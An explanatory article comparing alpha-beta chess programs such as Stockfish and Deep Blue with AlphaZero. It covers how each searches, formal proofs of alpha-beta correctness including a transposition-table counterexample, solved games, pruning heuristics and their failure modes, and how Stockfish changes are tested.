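# Verifying, testing and explaining game-playing programs: learned players such as AlphaZero compared with alpha-beta search

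## How do an alpha-beta program and AlphaZero choose a move?

Programs that play chess, draughts and similar board games date from the 1950s, and for half a century nearly all the strong ones had two main parts, both written by people. A search procedure looked ahead through moves and replies, and an evaluation function scored the positions where the search stopped. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had this design, as did the version of Stockfish, a free chess program, that won the Top Chess Engine Championship in 2016. Both used alpha-beta search, which finds the best move at a given depth without examining every line of play.

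In December 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which replaced the hand-written evaluation with a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. A training procedure adjusted these parameters while the program played millions of games against itself, starting from the rules and random moves. Within a day, it was playing chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) at a superhuman level.

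Anyone who relies on a game-playing program will want to know whether it works correctly, how to test it, and why it plays as it does. The answers depend on how the program chooses a move, so they differ between alpha-beta programs and AlphaZero.

### Alpha-beta search

A game tree contains every position reachable from a given one, linked by the legal moves. Noughts and crosses has only 5,478 legal positions, but its tree has up to 362,880 lines of play, because many lines lead to the same position. Chess has about 10^47 positions. Plaat (2026) calculates in the textbook *Learning to Play* that a computer spending one nanosecond on each position would need about 3 × 10^30 years.

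With unlimited time, a program could calculate every position's minimax value, which is the result when both sides play as well as possible. A finished game has a value of 1 if the program wins, 0 if it draws and −1 if it loses. Working backwards from these results, the program gives each earlier position the highest value among the positions one move later if it is its own turn, or the lowest if it is the opponent's. In chess this calculation almost never reaches the end of the game, so the program stops after a certain number of plies (a ply is one move by one side) and uses its evaluation function, a rule that scores a position without searching further.

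In 2017, Stockfish evaluated a position with a weighted sum of features. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), the preprint that announced AlphaZero, lists many of these features, including the value of the pieces, the squares they stand on, their mobility, pawn structure and king safety. The programmers tuned the weights partly by hand and partly by automatic methods. The sum was reliable only in quiet positions, with no captures or checks pending, so Stockfish first played out any pending captures and checks in a small extra search.

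Suppose the program searches two plies ahead from a position with two legal moves, A and B, each allowing two replies. From the program's point of view, the resulting positions are worth 3 and 5 after A, and 2 and 9 after B. The opponent wants a low score and will answer A with the reply that leads to 3, so A is worth 3. The program then examines the first reply to B, which scores 2. The opponent can therefore hold B to 2 or less whatever the other reply is worth, so the program skips that reply and plays A, with a value of 3. Examining all four positions would give the same move and value, and mathematicians have proved that skipping positions in this way gives the same result as a full search for any tree.

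Alpha-beta search is named after two bounds that it carries down the tree. Alpha is the score the program can already guarantee itself, and beta is the score the opponent can already hold it to. Alpha starts at minus infinity and beta at plus infinity. Move A raises alpha to 3, and the first reply to B lowers beta to 2. The search skips the rest of a branch once beta is no higher than alpha, so it doesn't examine the other replies to B.

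How many positions alpha-beta skips depends on the order of the moves. If the program had started with B, it would have had to look at all four positions. In a tree with w moves at every position and a depth of d plies, plain minimax scores w^d final positions. With perfect ordering, alpha-beta scores only w^⌈d/2⌉ + w^⌊d/2⌋ − 1 by Plaat's formula, where ⌈ ⌉ rounds up and ⌊ ⌋ rounds down. For ten moves and six plies, that is 1,999 instead of a million. Real programs therefore try to search the good moves first. Stockfish runs a shallow search, uses the result to order the moves for a deeper one, and repeats. It also stores earlier search results in a transposition table and reuses them when the same position comes up again. The search returns a score and a principal variation, the line of best play for both sides. Stockfish also skips or shortens some branches using rules of thumb, which,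 unlike an alpha-beta cutoff, can be wrong.

### AlphaZero

AlphaZero's network takes as input 119 grids of eight by eight squares, which encode where the pieces stood over the last eight positions, along with information such as castling rights and repetitions. It outputs a policy and a value. The policy gives a probability for each of 4,672 conceivable chess moves; the program sets the illegal ones to zero and rescales the rest. The value, between −1 and 1, is a forecast of the result. A single network produces both, though people often speak of a policy network and a value network because DeepMind's earlier Go program, AlphaGo, had two separate ones.

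A program could play the move with the highest policy probability, without searching. DeepMind tried this with AlphaGo Zero, the Go-only predecessor of AlphaZero. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports an Elo rating of 3,055 for the network alone and 5,185 with search. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about three games in four. The network plays well on its own, but much of the program's strength comes from search.

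That look-ahead is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows its tree selectively and averages the values of the positions it reaches. The *Alphazero Primer* from Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), an open program in which volunteers rebuilt AlphaZero, describes the search as a loop. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows one move after another until it reaches a position that the network has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates that position once, and the program passes the value back up the path, adding one visit to every move on it and updating that move's average. Earlier MCTS programs played random or semi-random games to the end from each new position, which is where the name "Monte Carlo" comes from, but AlphaZero does not.

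At every step of a simulation, the program follows the move with the highest score by this rule:

score = Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average value so far, from the point of view of the side to move. P is the move's prior, the probability the policy gave it. N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of those visits that went through the move, and c is a constant. Q favours moves that have turned out well, while the other term favours moves that the policy rates highly and the search has visited little. That term shrinks as more visits go through the move.

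Suppose c = 1 and the search has made 16 visits. Move X has a prior of 0.6, an average value of 0.10 and 12 visits, so it scores 0.10 + 0.6 × 4/13, about 0.285. Move Y has a prior of 0.3, an average value of 0.05 and 4 visits, so it scores 0.05 + 0.3 × 4/5 = 0.29. The search visits Y next, although X has the higher prior and average value. Twenty other legal moves share the remaining 0.1 of the prior equally, and none has been visited. According to Lc0's primer, AlphaZero counts an unvisited move as a draw, with value 0, so each of these scores 0.02. If the visit to Y returns a value of 0.05, Y drops to about 0.256, X rises to about 0.290, and the search returns to X.

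In practice c grows with the logarithm of the visits, by a formula given in *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020). With that paper's settings, c starts at 2.5 and reaches about 6.4 after a million visits, so a long search gives more weight to trying neglected moves as it goes on.

When the time is up, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits. If the search above stopped at 16, it would play X, even though Y had the higher score. Visits are also the usual measure of how much MCTS searches before a move.

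Averaging can choose a different move from minimax. In the small tree with moves A and B, a plain average would rate A at 4 and B at 5.5, and so pick B, which minimax rejects. MCTS mostly avoids this error because it visits some replies more than others. At the opponent's turn, its rule favours replies that are good for the opponent, so over time the reply to B that scores 2 gets far more weight than the one that scores 9. Silver and colleagues also see an advantage in averaging, because the odd mistakes in a neural network's scores tend to cancel in an average over many positions, whereas minimax carries the largest of them up to the root. Plaat describes the same weakness of minimax, but adds that in practice it seldom makes a deeper search worse.

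Training is a loop around this search. The program plays both sides of a game, with 800 simulations before each move. It picks moves in proportion to their visits, and adds random noise to the priors at the current position, so that it also tries moves the network would dismiss. At the end the rules supply the result z, which is 1, 0 or −1. Every position of the game now comes with two targets: z for the value v, and for the policy p the shares of visits that the search gave to each move, written π. The training procedure then changes the network's parameters θ a little, so as to reduce the loss

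l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + λ‖θ‖²

The squared term penalises a wrong forecast of the result. The sum over all moves pulls the policy towards the visit shares. The last term, with a small weight λ, keeps the parameters from growing large, which guards against memorising the training games. In the position with X and Y, X has a prior of 0.6 and a visit share of 0.75, so training raises its prior. Y has a prior of 0.3 and a visit share of 0.25, so training lowers its prior. If the side to move won and the network had forecast 0.1, the squared term is 0.81, and training moves the forecast towards 1.

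The training loop improves play because the search usually finds stronger moves than the network's policy alone. The network learns to predict the search's choices without searching, and the improved network then makes the next search stronger. Each forecast of the outcome is trained to match the result of a single game between two copies of the same imperfect player. It is never compared with the minimax value, which nobody knows for most chess positions.

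For chess, DeepMind ran 700,000 training steps of 4,096 positions each, drawn from 44 million games. The training took nine hours, and 5,000 of Google's specialised chips (TPUs) generated the games.

### The matches against Stockfish

In a 100-game match reported in the 2017 preprint, AlphaZero played Stockfish at one minute a move. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It searched 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish searched 70 million.

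Objections followed within days. *AlphaZero Chess*, Doggers's article for Chess.com, collected reactions, including a long one from Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers. Romstad said that a fixed minute per move wasted the effort his team had put into making Stockfish decide when to think longer. He added that the version of Stockfish was a year old, that it ran more parallel search threads than anyone had properly tested, and that its one-gigabyte transposition table was far too small for that many threads. He expected many more draws under normal conditions, and considered the match a comparison of "apples to orangutans". The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura objected that, as he understood it, AlphaZero ran on a Google supercomputer and Stockfish on something like his laptop.

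DeepMind's full paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues), appeared in *Science* in December 2018 and addressed most of these complaints. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the championship. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost 6. It also beat a January 2018 development version of Stockfish and a version with a strong opening book, and it still came out ahead with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. AlphaZero now searched 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish 60 million. *Inside the (deep) mind of AlphaZero*, by the chess writer Albert Silver (2018), adds that Stockfish this time had 32 gigabytes for its table, as well as endgame tablebases, which give the exact result of every position with few pieces left.

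Hardware is the only objection that a rerun could not settle, because Stockfish cannot use TPUs and AlphaZero's design depends on them. The word "supercomputer" fits the hardware used to train AlphaZero, but the program played its matches on a single machine with four TPUs, each roughly as fast as a high-end graphics card. The result looks sound for the programs of that time, but it is now out of date, because Lc0 has far surpassed AlphaZero and Stockfish has used a learned evaluation since version 12.

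A match score gives little idea of where each kind of search goes wrong. Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021) studied this in *Chess AI* using Plaskett's puzzle, a composed position that stumped several grandmasters in 1987. White has a forced checkmate in 15 moves, beginning with a knight check and including a sacrifice that looks hopeless. On a corrected version of the puzzle, Stockfish 14 needed 24 minutes on an ordinary processor to find the mate, probably because its heuristics ranked the sacrifice low and so gave it only a shallow search. Lc0 did not find the mate in 60 million positions. Its policy gave the winning check a prior of 7.4% and another knight move 15.8%, and 92.5% of the search effort then went to that other move. Once the researchers played the first move for it, Lc0 found the mate after 5.5 million positions, where Stockfish needed about 500 million. This is only one, very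 unusual puzzle, but it shows that a selective search may hardly look at a move that its policy misjudges.

### Verification, validation and explainability

Verification means showing, ideally by proof, that a program meets its specification, an exact statement of what the program must do. Validation means showing by evidence that the program does what its users need in practice. Both terms come from software engineering. Lecture slides from UC Irvine take their definitions from a 1984 article by Barry Boehm and reduce them to the questions "Am I building the product right?" and "Am I building the right product?" Boehm defined validation fairly narrowly, as checking the finished software against its requirements. In NASA's software handbook, validation also means checking that the requirements themselves are right and suit the users and the place of use, in both normal and abnormal conditions.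 ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft international specification, applies both terms to AI systems, with formal methods, simulation and evaluation as the means.

A program can meet its specification without meeting its users' needs, and vice versa. For example, a chess program might provably return the best move at a depth of twelve plies, as specified, but be useless to a coach who needs moves that a beginner can follow. Another might satisfy all its users for years despite a bug in its rule for en passant captures.

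Explainability is the degree to which a person can get a true and usable account of why the program chose a move. A printout of every multiplication in AlphaZero's network would be true, but nobody could use it. An explanation such as "It wanted the open file" is easy to use but may well be false. In an editorial that accompanied the *Science* paper, quoted by Albert Silver, Kasparov praised AlphaZero's style but conceded that explainability "is still an issue".

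None of the three is a property of a program as a whole. Each applies separately to four things:

| | Alpha-beta program (Stockfish in 2017) | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| Rules code | Hand-written | Hand-written |
| Search procedure | Alpha-beta with extra pruning rules | MCTS, steered by the policy |
| Evaluation | Weighted sum of handcrafted features | Value output of the network |
| Move played | Highest score after search | Most visits after search |

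In both programs, the rules code generates the legal moves and detects when a game is over, and its specification is the rulebook. AlphaZero did not have to learn the rules, because ordinary code supplies them to the search and removes any illegal move to which the network gives a probability. Whether AlphaZero plays legally therefore depends on that code, not the network.

The search procedure is also ordinary code, about a page long in its basic form, and a programmer can check it line by line against a description. The result of an alpha-beta search has a clear definition, which is the minimax value of the tree down to the chosen depth. MCTS chooses the most visited move, and it is much less obvious what that move is supposed to be, beyond the result of following the rule.

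A correct search can still choose the wrong move if the evaluation is wrong. For example, if the position scored 2 in the small tree really deserved a 6, B would have been worth 6 and the program should have played it. An evaluation can be checked exactly only against the true minimax value, which is unknown for most chess positions.

The user sees only the move, and a good move is weak evidence that the parts that produced it work correctly. In the small tree, for example, the program plays A whenever either position after B scores below 3, no matter how wrong the scores are.

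## What can be proved about alpha-beta search?

Alpha-beta search skips most of the game tree, and the numbers it works with inside the tree are often not the minimax values of their positions. It is therefore not obvious that its final answer is correct. In 1975 Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved a theorem that states exactly what each of these numbers means, and later proofs about alpha-beta search build on it.

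### The Knuth-Moore theorem

The range between alpha and beta is called the window. Let m be the minimax value of a position and r the number that the search returns when it starts there with a window from α to β. Baudet (1977), in *On the Branching Factor of the Alpha-Beta Pruning Algorithm*, quotes the theorem as three cases:

- if m ≤ α, then r ≤ α
- if α < m < β, then r = m
- if m ≥ β, then r ≥ β

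Alpha-beta search returns a position's exact minimax value if that value lies inside the window between alpha and beta. If the value lies outside the window, the search returns a number on the same side of it, so a result no higher than alpha means that the position is worth no more than alpha. The window at the root runs from minus infinity to plus infinity, so it contains every value and the search returns the minimax value of the whole tree.

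In the small tree with moves A and B, the search of B begins with alpha at 3 and returns 2. B may be worth much less than 2, but the program can choose A once the search shows that B is no better.

The proof is by induction on the tree. The theorem holds for a single position, where the search returns the score, and it holds for any larger tree if it holds for all the branches. In a larger tree, suppose it is the program's turn. The program searches the moves one at a time. If a branch returns a number no higher than alpha, the move is no better than what the program already has, so the program can safely ignore it. If the number falls between alpha and beta, it is the exact value of the move, and alpha rises to it. If the number is beta or more, the position is worth at least beta, because the program could play that move. The remaining moves can only make the position better for the program,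 so it can safely stop searching.

If the search gets through all the moves without stopping, either alpha never rose and no move is worth more than the original alpha, or alpha rose and now equals the value of the best move. Both results agree with the theorem. The argument is the same at the opponent's turn, with high and low exchanged.

Knuth and Moore also studied how much work alpha-beta saves. Marsland (1986), in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*, credits them with the most elegant proof of the formula for the number of positions scored when moves are perfectly ordered. The review gives about 35 as the average number of moves in a chess position. With 35 moves in every position, a four-ply search by plain minimax scores 35⁴ = 1,500,625 positions, while alpha-beta with perfect ordering scores 35² + 35² − 1 = 2,449.

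The two squares count the final positions needed for the two halves of the argument. Showing that the program can get at least m requires one good move at each of its own turns but all 35 replies at each of the opponent's turns, which makes 35² final positions. Showing that it can get no more than m requires all 35 moves at each of the program's turns and one good reply to each, which makes another 35². The final position of the principal variation is counted in both halves, so 1 is subtracted.

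Baudet analysed trees whose final positions have random, independent scores, so move order carries no information. If each position has w moves, each extra ply then multiplies the work, on average, by a factor that grows in proportion to w/ln w, compared with √w under perfect ordering. A bad order slows the search but cannot change the value it returns.

### Machine-checked proofs

A proof on paper may have gaps, and a programmer who changes a line of the algorithm may break it without noticing. Some researchers have therefore redone the proofs with proof assistants, programs that check every logical step. *Alpha-Beta Pruning Verified* (Nipkow, 2024) reports proofs of several versions of alpha-beta in the proof assistant Isabelle.

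Two of these versions differ in what they return when the value lies outside the window. The "fail-hard" version, which Knuth and Moore studied, never returns less than alpha, even when all the program's moves turn out badly. The "fail-soft" version, introduced by John Fishburn, returns the best number it found, even if that is far below alpha. In both versions, if the result r is at or below alpha, then the minimax value m is no higher than r. Fishburn proved this for fail-soft and took it as an advantage over fail-hard, but Nipkow found that it holds for fail-hard too. Nipkow also proved that fail-soft does have an advantage, which is that its result is always at least as close to m as fail-hard's, and sometimes closer, although both versions search the same positions.

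The Isabelle work also revealed a weakness in a much-cited 1989 paper by John Hughes, which derives a short alpha-beta program from the definition of the minimax value. Nipkow suspected that the program was too simple to prune everything it should, and Hughes confirmed this by comparing it with the standard algorithm on random trees. A proof of correctness would not have shown the problem, because such a proof covers the value returned and not the number of positions searched.

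### The problem with transposition tables

Real programs almost always run alpha-beta with a transposition table. Each entry in the table holds a value, the depth of the search that produced it, and a flag that marks the value as exact, a lower bound or an upper bound. The program can use an entry in place of a new search only if the stored depth is at least as great as the depth of the new search.

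A transposition table makes it hard to specify what an alpha-beta program should return. Without a table, a search to depth 2 should return the minimax value of the tree cut off at two plies. With one, the program may reach a position it has already searched to depth 4 and reuse that result. The answer then comes from a tree that is deeper in some places than in others, so it need not match the minimax value at any single depth. The table entry does not record which tree its value came from, and that value may itself depend on entries from other searches.

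Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2025), in *Formal Verification of Minimax Algorithms*, propose a specification that allows for this. An answer is correct if it is a correct alpha-beta result for at least one tree, which they call a witness. The witness must be part of the real game tree and contain every position down to the requested depth. Below that depth it may stop anywhere, but each position must have either all of its legal moves or none. If a witness could include only some of a position's moves, almost any answer would have one. Each table entry must also have its own witness.

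The researchers used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, to prove that a version of the algorithm published on Wikipedia meets the specification. The proof is about 850 lines long, and Dafny checks it in four seconds. As far as the researchers know, it is the first for a depth-limited alpha-beta search with a table. Because real tables constantly overwrite old results, their model allows entries to vanish or change at any moment, as long as each has a witness.

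The researchers then tried to prove a closely related version from Marsland's 1986 article correct, leaving out the part that remembers the best move. The proof failed because Dafny could not rule out a case in which a stored bound raises alpha above the value that the search finally returns. Using this hint, they built a small tree where this happens.

In their tree, the program is to move in position V and has two moves, L and R. After L, the opponent's reply leads to a position that the evaluation function scores at 0, but from there the program can choose between 3 and 4. After R, the opponent can choose between 2 and 1. At two plies, L is worth 0 and R is worth 1, so V is worth 1. In the full tree, L is worth 4, and so is V. The two-ply tree and the full tree are the only witnesses, because the only positions below the second ply are the two that score 3 and 4, and a witness must include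 both or neither.

Earlier, the program searched V to depth 4 with a window from 0 to 2. It reached the 3, saw that this was above beta, stopped, and stored a lower bound of 3. That is correct, since V is worth 4 in the full tree. Now it searches V again, to depth 2 and with a window from 0 to 5:

1. It finds the stored entry, whose depth is sufficient, and raises alpha from 0 to 3.
2. It searches L, which scores 0.
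3. It searches R, where the first reply scores 2. The opponent can hold R to 2, which is below alpha, so the program skips the reply that scores 1.
4. It returns 2, the higher of the two results.

Returning 2 would be acceptable for a window from 3 to 5, because a result below alpha only means that the position is worth no more than that result. But the search began with a window from 0 to 5, so the rest of the program will treat 2 as exact, even though no witness has that value. The paper also gives a complete run that starts with an empty table, searches V twice in this way, and returns 2 as the exact value of the root.

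*Alpha-Beta Pruning* (Nipkow 2024), a set of Isabelle files, includes a proof that narrowing the window with a stored bound is safe when the search that stored the bound and the search that uses it cover the same tree. In the counterexample, the bound comes from the full tree, but the new search covers only the first two plies. The Wikipedia version avoids this problem by using a stored bound only if it ends the search immediately. The stored lower bound of 3 is less than the beta of 5, so that version ignores the entry, examines both replies to R and returns 1.

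It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Wesselink and colleagues caution that their result does not make Marsland's version incorrect as a practical search algorithm, and they leave open whether the fault lies in the algorithm or in their specification. Their tree is hand-made, so it doesn't show how often the same pattern would occur in real games. A comment in Marsland's code warns that this use of stored bounds is not valid in a selective search, meaning one that drops some moves. The search in the counterexample drops moves only through alpha-beta cutoffs, so the warning doesn't cover it. It took almost forty years after the algorithm was published for anyone to prove the problem, which supports the researchers' view that testing alone is a poor way to find such errors.

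Their proof treats two positions as the same only if the positions and everything that can follow from them match exactly. Real programs, however, look positions up by a number computed from the placement of the pieces, as Marsland describes, and two different positions can occasionally share a number. The proof covers the published algorithm but not the source code of any playing program.

### Tablebases and solved games

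When a search reaches the end of the game on every line, it doesn't need an evaluation function. The scores come from the rules, and the minimax value of the tree is the true result of the position. Mixed depths are also no longer a problem, because every search to the end of the game from the same position covers the same tree. For chess positions with few pieces left, programs can look up the result in a tablebase.

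A program builds a tablebase by working backwards from the end of the game. It lists every position with a given set of pieces and marks those in which the game is already over, such as checkmates. Then, one ply at a time, it marks a position as a win for the side to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and as a loss if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. When it can mark no more wins or losses, the remaining positions are draws. Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, so the program has to build the smaller tables first.

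A second program can check the finished table without rebuilding it, provided that the table records how many plies each win or loss takes. A win in five plies, for example, requires a move to a loss in four. If every entry is consistent with the entries for the positions one ply later, the whole table is correct, again by induction. Without the ply counts, a wrong table could pass the check. If two positions lead only to each other, play repeats forever and both are draws, but a table that listed one as a win and the other as a loss would still be consistent. Even with ply counts, the check relies on the code for the rules, so it will miss a mistake in that code if both programs share it.

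Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta used tables of this kind to solve checkers (draughts on an eight-by-eight board). The group started with one piece on the board and worked up to ten, according to Live Science's *Computer Program Can't Lose at Checkers*. *Building the Checkers 10-Piece Endgame Databases* gives a total of about 444 billion positions for the tables up to eight pieces. The tables up to ten pieces hold 39 trillion, which took up 237 gigabytes after compression, according to IEEE Spectrum. Going from eight pieces to ten multiplied the number of positions by almost 90, so extending the tables to the 24 pieces of the opening position was impractical. Instead, the group searched forward from the start of the game until the search reached positions already in the tables.

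Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) announced in *Checkers Is Solved* that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Dozens of computers had worked on it over 18 years, according to Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers*. Schaeffer told Live Science that there was no error in the result. The paper is more careful, reporting independent verification of important components of the proof and accepting that some readers may remain sceptical.

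*Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) proved that Othello is also a draw, using a modified version of Edax, a strong alpha-beta program. The game has about 10^28 positions, far too many to tabulate. Takizawa first listed all the positions that can arise after ten moves, almost three million counting mirror images and rotations as one, and had Edax estimate the result of each. An algorithm then picked 2,587 of them whose predicted results, if correct, would together prove that the opening position is a draw. To confirm these predictions, Edax searched from about 1.5 billion later positions, each with 36 empty squares, to the end of the game. It examined about 1.5 × 10^18 positions in total.

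The Knuth-Moore theorem greatly reduces the computation needed for such a proof. The score in Othello is the difference in the number of stones, but proving a draw only requires knowing whether a line is won, drawn or lost. Takizawa could therefore run many of the searches with a window from −1 to +1. A result outside this window is only a bound on the score, but it is enough to show who wins.

Edax's evaluation function helped choose which positions to search and in what order, but the proof does not depend on its estimates. Where they were wrong, the search took longer. Takizawa suspects that the estimates have large, systematic errors in lopsided positions that rarely occur in real games. Much of the computing time went on positions where one side already seemed clearly ahead. Skipping these positions would have saved a lot of work, but the result would then have depended partly on estimates.

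Takizawa considers the result "nearly indisputable". Most of the calculation ran on machines with error-correcting memory, and anyone can repeat parts of it with the published software. But the result still relies on Edax's code, which is a weaker basis than a machine-checked proof. Checkers and Othello are also only weakly solved, which means that a program can get at least a draw from the opening position against any opponent. Takizawa's program never loses, but it may fail to exploit a blunder, so it could meet this standard and still draw with a beginner.

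These results also give testers a set of correct answers to measure a learned player against. No such set exists for chess as a whole. Takizawa speculates that chess might be the next great game to be weakly solved, but thinks this may take theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster computers.

### What the theorem leaves open

In an ordinary chess position, the search has to stop long before the end of the game. *Functional Data Structures and Algorithms* (Nipkow, 2025), a textbook whose proofs have all been checked in Isabelle, allows for this. Its proof of the theorem starts with a finished tree whose final positions already have values, which may come from "some heuristic evaluation function". The proof requires only that these values can be ranked from worst to best, so the theorem would hold even if they were random numbers.

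In a four-ply search with 35 moves per position, alpha-beta can reach the same result from 2,449 scores that plain minimax reaches from 1,500,625, but the theorem does not show that any of those scores is right. The theorem also applies only to the plain algorithm, without the extra pruning rules that programs such as Stockfish add.

Marsland gives an example in which a correct search leads to a serious mistake. A white bishop attacks the black queen along a diagonal. Black cannot save the queen, but can delay its loss by pushing a pawn into the bishop's path. The bishop takes the pawn and attacks the queen again. Black can repeat this with three more pawns, so after eight plies Black has lost four pawns but still has the queen. A program that searches eight plies, and then follows up only captures in a simple way, may evaluate this line as losing four pawns but saving the queen. That evaluation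 is the exact minimax value of the tree it searched, but if the program plays the line, it will lose the four pawns and then the queen.

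## Does a proved search make a transparent chess program?

Strong chess programs take shortcuts that the Knuth-Moore theorem does not cover. These let a program look further ahead in the same time, but some can change the move it plays. Even when no part of a program is learned, the people who wrote it and can read every line of its code often can't predict or explain what it does.

### Shortcuts that can go wrong

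In most chess positions, making a move is better than passing. Null-move pruning uses this to save time. The program lets the side to move pass, which the rules of chess forbid, and then searches two or three plies less deeply than usual. If the result is still beta or more, the program assumes that a real move would also reach beta and skips the rest of the branch.

The assumption fails in zugzwang, a position in which every legal move harms the player who has to make it. Suppose each side has only a king and a pawn. The pawns block each other, and each king stands next to both, guarding its own and attacking the other. The player to move must move the king away, which loses the pawn and then the game. If it is White's turn, White is lost, but a program that lets White pass will score the position as a win for White, because Black would then have to move away.

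Programmers therefore usually switch null-move pruning off when the side to move is in check or has few pieces left. This prevents most of the errors but not all, because zugzwang sometimes occurs with more pieces on the board.

Late move reductions rely on good move ordering. The program searches the first one or two moves in a position to full depth and the later ones less deeply. If a later move scores above alpha, the program searches it again to full depth. Otherwise it drops the move. A sacrifice that pays off only several moves later may look bad in the reduced search and so not get the full one. The reduced searches get deeper as the whole search does, so the program may still find the sacrifice, but it may run out of time first.

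The transposition table causes other errors, because two different positions can share the number that the program uses to look them up, which is called a hash collision. Programs typically use 64-bit numbers, of which there are about 1.8 × 10^19. At 60 million positions a second, Stockfish's speed in the 2018 match, a three-minute search covers about 10^10 positions. If all of them were different, about three pairs would share a number by chance. When the program reaches one position of such a pair and finds the other's entry in the table, it uses the wrong position's score. Most wrong scores deep in the tree don't affect the final move, but this isn't guaranteed.

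The value of a chess position can also depend on how the players reached it, because a player can claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time. A table that records only the current position may list it as a win when one more visit would let the opponent claim a draw. Programs check for repetitions separately, but a score that already accounts for a repetition can still enter the table and give a wrong result when a search reaches the position by different moves.

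The same program may play different moves in the same position. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's predecessor, said in a 1996 interview (Horgan, *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*) that Deep Blue might behave differently when restarted with identical software and hardware, because many processors shared the search. A programmer investigating a bad move may therefore be unable to reproduce it.

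### The horizon effect

In Marsland's example, the horizon effect makes the program give up four pawns and then lose its queen anyway. The search scores nothing beyond its last ply, so a move that merely delays a loss past that point looks as good as one that prevents it. A ten-ply search would have reached the capture of the queen, and the program would have kept its pawns. But searching deeper does not remove the horizon effect, because a ten-ply search would make the same mistake if the program had a fifth pawn to put in the bishop's way.

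A search can miss a way to save the game, as well as a loss, if it lies beyond the horizon. Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, report two cases from the 1997 match. Deep Blue lost the first game but could have drawn it after the exchange of queens if it had searched a few plies further. In the second game it allowed Kasparov a perpetual check, an endless series of checks that draws the game, because the draw lay slightly beyond its horizon. Kasparov also missed the draw and resigned.

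### Testing changes by playing games

Null-move pruning and late move reductions cannot be proved correct, since both are sometimes wrong. Programmers keep them because the program wins more games with them. The Stockfish project decides whether to accept changes to such techniques through Fishtest, a system in which volunteers' computers play the changed version against the current one.

Fishtest uses a sequential probability ratio test, which checks the results as they come in and stops once the evidence is strong enough. The test compares two hypotheses, for example that the change adds nothing and that it adds 2 Elo points. It divides the probability of the results under the second hypothesis by their probability under the first, and takes the logarithm. The change passes if this logarithm reaches ln(0.95/0.05), about 2.94, and fails if it drops to −2.94. These limits keep the chance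 of either wrong decision at about 5%.

A bad change fails quickly, but a small improvement takes many games to confirm. A lead of 2 Elo points means scoring only 50.3%. If half the games are draws and the games are independent, the test needs about 80,000 games on average to pass such a change. A change normally has to pass at a fast time limit and then at a slower one.

The same kind of evidence supports whole releases. According to its release notes, Stockfish 19 (2026), the latest version, gains up to 44 Elo points over version 18, equivalent to scoring about 56%, and wins more than three times as many game pairs as it loses. A game pair is two games from the same opening with colours reversed, so that an unbalanced opening favours neither version.

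These tests are validation, and they are far more thorough than those most software gets. But they measure only success in games from a particular set of openings. According to Stockfish's notes for version 16.1, the openings have come from the open database of the chess site Lichess since that version. The games do not show why a change helps, and a rule that gives the wrong answer in a few rare positions will pass if it gains enough elsewhere.

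The project also has a check that is closer to verification. Each version of the code comes with a count of the positions it searches in a fixed set of test problems. *Dev Builds » 20260131-1146* (VandeVondele, 2026) gives the count for version 18, released on 31 January 2026, as 2,050,811. If the count changes after a programmer meant only to tidy the code, the edit has gone wrong. An unchanged count suggests that the new code searches as the old code did, but the old code may have been wrong.

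### Stockfish's learned evaluation

In September 2020, Stockfish 12 introduced a small neural network, called NNUE, to score positions. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, trace the design to Yu Nasu's work on shogi and report an immediate gain of 80 Elo points. Stockfish kept its hand-written evaluation until version 16.1, in February 2024, when the developers removed it and announced a "fully neural network-based approach" in the release notes.

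AlphaZero's large network would be far too slow for a search that scores tens of millions of positions a second. NNUE, short for "efficiently updatable neural network" (with the letters reversed), is small and exploits how little one move changes the board. Its inputs record which piece stands on which square, in relation to the king. For each piece, the first layer adds a list of learned numbers to a set of running totals. When a knight moves from f3 to e5, the program subtracts the list for a knight on f3 and adds the one for a knight on e5, without recalculating the rest. A few small layers then turn the totals into a score. The version that Pálsson and Björnsson studied had eight sets of these small layers and chose one according to the number of pieces on the board.

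According to the notes for version 19, training used hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a strong network from Lc0, the open program modelled on AlphaZero. The leading alpha-beta program has therefore learned its evaluation partly from an AlphaZero-style network. The Knuth-Moore theorem still applies to its basic search, but people can no longer read its evaluation as a list of chess rules.

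Version 16.1 also added a second, smaller network for easily decided positions, which stayed through versions 17 and 18. Version 19 removed it, and the notes mention better play in positions where it had underperformed. The program as a whole had therefore kept getting stronger from release to release while it used a known kind of component that was weak in some of the positions it handled.

### Deep Blue's 44th move

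Deep Blue had no neural network, but one of its moves became famous partly because people could not explain it. In the first game of the 1997 match, it was losing when it moved a rook to d1, a bad move that ended the game almost at once. In *Did Kasparov Meet a Superior Intelligence?*, a 2015 radio essay that draws on a book by the statistician Nate Silver, Boyd says Kasparov puzzled over the move all evening. With the help of his own chess computer, Kasparov supposedly concluded that Deep Blue was trying to lure him into a long losing line, and that it must be searching extraordinarily deeply.

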